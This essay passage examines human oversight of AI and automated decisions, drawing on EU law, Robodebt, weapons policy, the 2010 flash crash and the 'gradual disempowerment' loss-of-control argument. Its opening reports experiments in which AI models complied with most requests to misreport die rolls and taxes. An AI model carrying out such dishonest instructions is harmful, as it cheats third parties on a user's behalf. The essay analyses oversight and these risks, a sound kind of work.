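The first experiment had 597 participants. In the second, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were almost the same as in the first.

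The dial may exaggerate the effect. It had seven settings, and only the one for full accuracy counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have looked dishonest six times out of seven. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues used the reported numbers instead of the dial settings. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents, and people might be more careful if they could lose their jobs.

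In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI model. They asked for about as much cheating from the AI as from the human in the die game, and only slightly more in a game about declaring income for tax. But human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

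The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting the die to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most. With a general reminder about honesty, three of the four models still cheated in most cases.

A company that replaces employees with agents may therefore lose people who would have refused a dishonest order. Such orders may also become harder to find, since a manager who only set a profit target can say they never wanted anyone to cheat. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that make this excuse easy. A company could have managers write down which methods an agent may not use, and keep the record.

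### The overseer in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. These include AI that assesses whether people are creditworthy, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An overseer must be able to

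- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

If software identifies someone remotely from their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Under Article 26, the organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

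None of this applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (updated October 2026). One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. By October, only the standard on quality management was ready, and the rest were still in development. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) considers the duties excessive and says the amendments merely bought time.

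The delay could help if regulators use it to find out what works. Article 14 specifies what an overseer must be able to do, but doesn't require the provider to measure how many mistakes overseers catch. Its clause on automation bias is particularly weak because it relies on overseers being aware of the bias. In the experiment with biased autocomplete, people who received a warning still moved towards the suggestions, so awareness may not be enough.

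### When a score is the decision

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and doesn't depend on whether a program counts as AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

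An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's highest court made this harder in December 2023. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

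In effect, the court treated the score as having the real authority, even though the bank had the formal authority. The ruling also closed a practical gap, since the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency that could explain it claimed it hadn't made a decision.

The court did not say how much independent judgment a lender must exercise to avoid drawing strongly on a score. As in the Utah pilot, a high rate of agreement, here between the lender's decisions and the scores, can't settle this alone. European regulators' guidelines say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

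When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, the person affected can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The human then checks decisions only for people who ask. If a lender wrongly refuses 400 applicants and 5% of them request a review, even a perfect reviewer would help only 20.

### Human judgment over weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. The main US policy on them is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. The United States has explained that this judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

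Most of the human role therefore comes before an attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. Engineers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to see a weapon's status and switch it off. Anyone who authorises a weapon's use must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive does not require the senior review for some defensive weapons, such as human-supervised guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles.

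The directive mainly addresses what Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven call tracing, since it identifies officials and commanders who must understand a weapon before using it. Its weakness is that the department both writes the rules and judges whether they have been met. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, the department's second-ranking official can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, and a future administration can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. The directive would do little to protect citizens from a government that wanted to use such weapons on them.

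### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes staff from a process. Before the scheme began in 2015, staff investigated discrepancies between people's tax records and the income they had declared while claiming benefits, sometimes by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, a computer found the discrepancies and notified people, who had to explain them online. If they didn't, the computer divided their annual income evenly across the year and used the result to calculate a debt.

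Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. They earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The computer would record A$1,000 of income for each fortnight they were on benefits, though they had earned nothing then, and generate a demand for repayment. They might need payslips from years earlier to disprove the debt.

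A court later found that the government had claimed about A$1.7 billion in such debts from roughly 433,000 people. In July 2023 a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes reported that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. An employee who looked at a file could have seen that the person had been out of work, and could have asked for more evidence.

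But human review alone would not have made the scheme lawful. Department lawyers warned in 2014 that the averaging might not comply with the law. The government involved staff more after public criticism in 2017, but the averaging continued until November 2019. To stop it, a reviewer would have needed authority over the rule as well as over individual cases.

The European rules would also be hard to apply to Robodebt. The AI Act treats software that public authorities use to reclaim benefits as high-risk, but it isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, and Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic. Article 22 of the GDPR would fit better, although governments can pass laws authorising automated decisions if those laws include safeguards.

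### Proof before use

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues against relying on mandatory human review of government algorithms, a safeguard that Robodebt might seem to support. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two problems. People mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice, and struggle to tell which is which. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, since officials can promise that a person will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's vendor can blame that person.

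Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. It would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval.

Under the AI Act, public bodies and lenders must assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights, describe their human oversight and notify a regulator before first using the system. But they don't have to prove that the oversight works or wait for approval. The weapons directive does require tests and approval, but not approval by the public.

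Under Green's proposal, the government would have had to defend income averaging before sending any debt notices, and its own lawyers' warning would have been hard to answer. But an agency would have to repeat at least some of the tests whenever a vendor updated the model. The rule could also keep a worse human process in place, because nobody has to prove that the existing process works. If staff wrongly refuse 6% of benefit claims and an algorithm would wrongly refuse 2%, each year spent gathering evidence means more wrongful refusals.

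Another reply is that a duty to oversee is useful even if overseers miss most mistakes, because it makes someone accountable when everyone involved could otherwise blame the computer. A person wrongly told they owe a debt can demand an explanation from a named official, and an official who expects to give one has a reason to read the file.

This is a good argument for placing duties on organisations, but a much weaker one for placing them on the employee at the screen. Because Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, the court could hold her to account, but that duty did not save Herzberg or lead to charges against Uber. Most Robodebt debts had no human approver, yet the Royal Commission was able to trace responsibility to particular ministers and senior officials because it could demand documents and question witnesses. However, its report came nearly four years after the averaging stopped.

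The AI Act mostly takes the better approach by fining providers and the organisations that use their systems, rather than the employees who oversee those systems. Employers can still discipline or dismiss an overseer who misses a mistake, so Article 26's requirement that overseers have competence, authority and support matters a great deal. An employer who gives someone 400 files a day to approve shouldn't be able to blame them for missing a mistake in one.

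### Testing oversight before December 2027

Regulators could test much of this before the AI Act's oversight duties begin. They could take lenders' offices that use the same credit software and randomly assign them to two groups. One group would follow Article 14, with trained overseers who can override the software. The other would do the same, but each office would first have to show that its overseers caught a set share of planted errors, and change their workload or training until they did. The errors would be planted in fictional applications, so no real applicant would lose a loan because of them.

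Researchers would later plant new errors in both groups. If overseers caught 30% of them under Article 14 alone, detecting a rise to 50% would take about 95 planted errors in each group (at 5% significance and 80% power), or more if each overseer handled several. Researchers should also count wrongful overrides and compare both groups with the software alone.

Finding out who takes the blame would require a separate study. After each serious incident, independent investigators could list the decisions that might have prevented it and the people who had the authority to make them. Researchers could then compare this list with the people and organisations that were fined, dismissed or prosecuted.

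If overseers caught most errors under Article 14 alone, Green's extra step would be hard to justify. If they caught most errors only after the offices had to prove that oversight worked, lawmakers should require that proof. If overseers missed most errors in both groups and were also the ones who lost their jobs, the law would give organisations someone to blame without protecting the loan applicants they reject.

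## Do many separate delegations add up to a loss of control?

A regulator can check whether one lender's overseers catch mistakes. But lenders, employers and ministries are all handing work to AI at the same time. Even if each does it carefully, people as a whole could lose influence over how their society develops.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how many separate delegations could add up to a loss of control. In its scenario, nobody ever decides to hand over control, and every AI may do what its users ask. Most other loss-of-control scenarios involve an AI that betrays people or seizes power.

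### The argument in six steps

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and cooperate.
2. AI becomes able to do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply, and organisations that keep people in it lose out to those that replace them.
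3. As institutions need people less, people lose leverage over them. Deliberate steering weakens too, because people without wages have less to spend and can't go on strike.
4. Where institutions already profit from harming people, they can use AI to do so more effectively.
5. Losses in one part of society spread to others. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising, which weakens the laws and attitudes that might have restrained them.
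6. Eventually people can't command resources or influence outcomes, and they have no way to recover that power.

Delegations can add up to a loss of control even if none of them is a mistake. In December 2019, Paris transport workers went on strike over a pension reform. Most metro lines closed or ran few trains, but the two driverless lines kept running. Automating a metro line is easy to justify because trains can run more often. But if Paris automated every line, drivers could no longer put pressure on a government by stopping work, even though each conversion had been good for passengers.

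### How well the steps hold up

The claim that institutions serve people because they need people's support rests mostly on history. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend a lot of their oil money on their citizens. Those two countries are better examples of people lacking political power, since their citizens can't vote out their rulers.

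Even there, the evidence is mixed. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, though it still taxes wages and needs workers. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over many decades, found that relying more on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions, partly because they vote. Dependence on citizens probably helps keep rulers responsive, but other things do too. Nobody has seen a state that needs hardly any of its citizens, so we can't tell from history whether votes alone would keep its rulers responsive.

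Competition leaves organisations more choice, at least for now, than the argument suggests. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. They found that the companies used generative AI in very different ways, and that employers had a lot of discretion over whether a job came to require more or less skill. But these were large companies running early experiments. A company can easily choose not to copy its rivals while AI saves them 2% of their costs, but would struggle to if it saved them half.

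Law can also remove competitive pressure. Airlines don't undercut each other by flying large airliners with one pilot, because regulators require all airlines to use two. The same approach could keep people in other roles, but it depends on countries acting together. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least power.

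People may lose a role before AI can fill it. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and employers will have to automate sooner. Armstrong and Shah recall the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 warning to medical schools to stop training radiologists. If the schools had listened, breast-screening programmes would now have fewer radiologists to work alongside the software.

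The change could also begin while people still appear to be doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent agents. Those teams could drive out people who work alone if they are more efficient, even if their output reflects people's values less well. For example, a newsroom might keep all its editors but gradually let its AI's recommendations determine what it publishes.

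The claim that AI will make harmful businesses more effective depends partly on how models behave. The simulated AI consultants, for example, behaved almost as ethically in teams as alone once a newer model replaced the old one. Better-behaved models would weaken the claim but not eliminate it, because plenty of harm is legal and looks acceptable when each task is considered separately.

### Whether people would push back

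Kulveit and colleagues expect attempts to protect people in one part of society to cause problems in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone with payments funded by taxing AI companies. People would have enough to live on, but they would have less power over the government, because it would no longer depend on their taxes and they would depend on its payments.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. In it, society slides towards catastrophe with no serious opposition, which would be unusual. People react to what they expect a technology to do as well as to what it has done, so the prospect of powerful AI could set off strikes, new political movements and conflict. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it could redirect or reverse the trend.

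In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. The strike supports Jedlička's argument, because people saw a threat coming and organised against it. But it worked because the studios still needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the same strike would be weaker once AI could write the scripts. Pushback is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is still mostly a forecast and hardest to prove. *Position* uses the same reasoning to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

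Widespread delegation is not enough to establish the last and least certain of the six steps, that the loss of control would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

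### Votes, property and AI on the public's side

Even if AI did most of the work, people would still own the companies, elect governments and write the laws. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on this to defend its proposal for "A-corps", a form of company for AI agents, against fears of disempowerment. It argues that people "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI".

Formal authority may not keep people in control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which politicians still pass the laws but ask AI what to pass, how to write it and what the existing law means. Ownership may not preserve people's control for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

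Still, formal authority matters a lot when people are willing to use it. A parliament that has followed AI advice for ten years can reject the next recommendation, provided someone can explain what is wrong with it and officials carry out parliament's decision. Formal authority therefore protects people only if they also keep some independent expertise and some control over enforcement.

Cheap AI could supply part of that expertise. A tenants' group that can't afford a lawyer could have an AI read a 600-page planning application and find the clause that affects its members. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with faster competitors. But the developer will have AI too, and could use it to make the application ten times longer. Whether ordinary people gain depends on who has the better model and whether the AI they use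 acts in their interests.

Some people argue that a loss of relative power need not be bad. Many aristocrats lived comfortably after their class declined, and most other people became better off. If AI makes the economy much larger, people could own a small share of it and still be richer than they are today.

That is plausible for goods AI can make more of, but much less so for land and energy. Suppose total income rises 100-fold and people's income rises tenfold. If the prices of manufactured goods stayed the same, people could buy ten times as many. But if the same fraction of total income goes on land, and the amount of land is fixed, rents rise 100-fold. People who spend their usual share of income on land could then afford only a tenth as much of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Property rights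 and planning laws could prevent it, but only if people still had enough political power to keep them.

### Who decides what today

The best current figures on how people and AI agents divide decisions come from software development. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to build), while the agent made most of the decisions about how to build it.

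This is a sensible division, but it leaves people with a lot to check. On average, each instruction from a user led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, and a typical session had about four instructions. That is nearly 10,000 words per session, which take about 40 minutes to read, so many users probably direct work that they never inspect in full. But handing over more does not necessarily mean understanding less. Experts' instructions each led to about 12 actions and novices' to about five, and experts' sessions succeeded more often.

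The study counts all decisions equally, so choosing the colour of a button counts as much as choosing which customer data to collect. It also gives one average for seven months, which can't show whether people's share of decisions is falling. And it leaves out work that runs without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. If half of all work moved into such runs and people made none of the planning decisions there, their overall share would fall from 70% to 35%, while the published figure would stay at 70%.

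Google's figures can give opposite impressions depending on what is measured. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%, with human developers reviewing it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both figures can be true because a person can steer a change without writing any of it.

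The 88% is evidence that people take part in most changes, but not that they control them. Someone who redesigns the agent's solution and someone who types "try again" might both count as steering. The percentage can also stay the same while unsupervised work grows. If a team goes from 1,000 changes a month to 5,000, the remaining 12% grows from 120 changes to 600.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, although AI was automating some parts of it. In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. AI may have sped up some stages while others still limited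 the overall pace, or the situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements.

Outside software, the evidence is mostly descriptive. Armstrong and Shah found that workers were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff, for example, now watch a bot talk to customers instead of doing it themselves. Supervising can mean anything from diagnosing difficult failures to skimming text all day. The study did not measure how often supervisors changed the outcome, so we can't infer from it how much authority the new roles carry.

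### When everyone uses the same model

Separate organisations can also lose a protection that none of them provided deliberately, which is that they tend to make different mistakes.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same creditworthy person is one in 100,000. If all five use the same model with the same data, the chance is one in ten, because anyone refused by one lender is refused by all of them. Each lender has the same error rate either way, so a regulator who audits them one at a time would find no difference between the two cases.

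Han, Leibo and colleagues point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) that models of mixed human and AI populations typically assume the artificial agents are independent, but agents may behave alike because one company owns them. Buying agents from different developers helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

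An advantage of a shared model is that its developer can fix a fault for everybody at once, but the damage already done may be harder to undo. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. No AI was involved, and each customer had made a reasonable choice of supplier.

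### The flash crash of 2010

Traders delegated to computers early, so financial markets show what can happen when fast machines take over a role and people later decide they need a way to stop them. By 2010, computer programs did much of the trading in US shares. On the afternoon of 6 May that year, the Dow Jones index plunged to almost 1,000 points down on the day, then recovered most of the sudden drop within about 20 minutes.

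According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, an investment fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast-trading firms bought many of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Prosecutors later also blamed a trader in London for placing orders he meant to cancel, and economists still disagree about how much each cause mattered.

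Each program followed its instructions, and the danger came from how the programs reacted to each other. An automatic five-second pause at the Chicago exchange stopped the fall in the futures market, and prices then began to recover. Individual shares had no such pause, and some traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Within weeks, regulators introduced a five-minute halt for any large company's shares that moved 10% in five minutes. They later replaced it with price bands that block trades too far from recent prices. Machines kept trading, but people chose in advance when the machines would have to stop. The rule applied to everyone, so no firm lost business by being cautious. The rules have needed adjusting since. On 24 August 2015, they caused almost 1,300 halts, which made some funds harder to price.

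This is encouraging evidence that people can restore control after they have delegated a role. But the conditions were unusually good. Trades pass through exchanges, which could pause trading and cancel the worst trades, and prices reveal trouble within seconds. The regulators also didn't depend on the trading programs to find out what had gone wrong. If AI gradually takes over hiring, lending and official advice, there will be no single place to pause it and no sudden price drop to reveal a problem.

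### Signs that control is slipping

Those areas need measures that can reveal trouble before it becomes a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the complexity of laws. Legal complexity is a weak measure, because laws were complex long before AI. For AI research, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics that would help show whether oversight is keeping up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal definition, so any list of its signs is provisional.

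The most useful signs would measure whether people can still change what happens, rather than how much work AI does.

| What to measure | Worrying sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| How often objections from staff or the public change an AI system's decisions | People object as often, but less changes | The objections are weaker because the system is better |
| How long an organisation can run its essential services with its AI switched off | The time shrinks, or nobody has tried | The service now handles far more cases |
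| Share of a sector's decisions that depend on one developer's models | It rises, and nobody has a tested alternative | One developer is much better for now |
| Share of public revenue that comes from taxing wages | It falls for many years | The population is ageing, or tax rates have changed |
| Time between the first good evidence of harm and a change to the system | It gets longer | The remaining problems are harder |

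The last of these, slow correction, would be evidence of disempowerment only if institutions corrected mistakes more slowly with AI than they did before it. They could already be slow. Robodebt's income averaging, for example, lasted about five years after the government's own lawyers first warned about it.

Researchers can't hand one country's institutions to AI and keep a similar country as a control, but the two sides predict different things. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments that depend less on workers should follow public opinion less, even where elections haven't changed. If Jedlička is right, we should see people organise as AI spreads and win lasting limits on it.

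Researchers could list policies on which most voters disagree with the companies that profit from AI, then follow those policies for ten years in places that automate at different speeds. Richer places will probably automate sooner, so researchers would have to compare each place with its own past as well as with its neighbours. If voters won less often where automation was fastest, and kept losing after they organised, the argument would be much stronger. If they won as often as before, its central claim about leverage would be doubtful.

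People might not get clear evidence that they are losing the power to change course until they have lost it, so it makes sense to test that power while it is still easy to use. A benefits office could work without AI for one week a year and publish how many claims it decided, how many it got wrong, and how long it took to clear the backlog.
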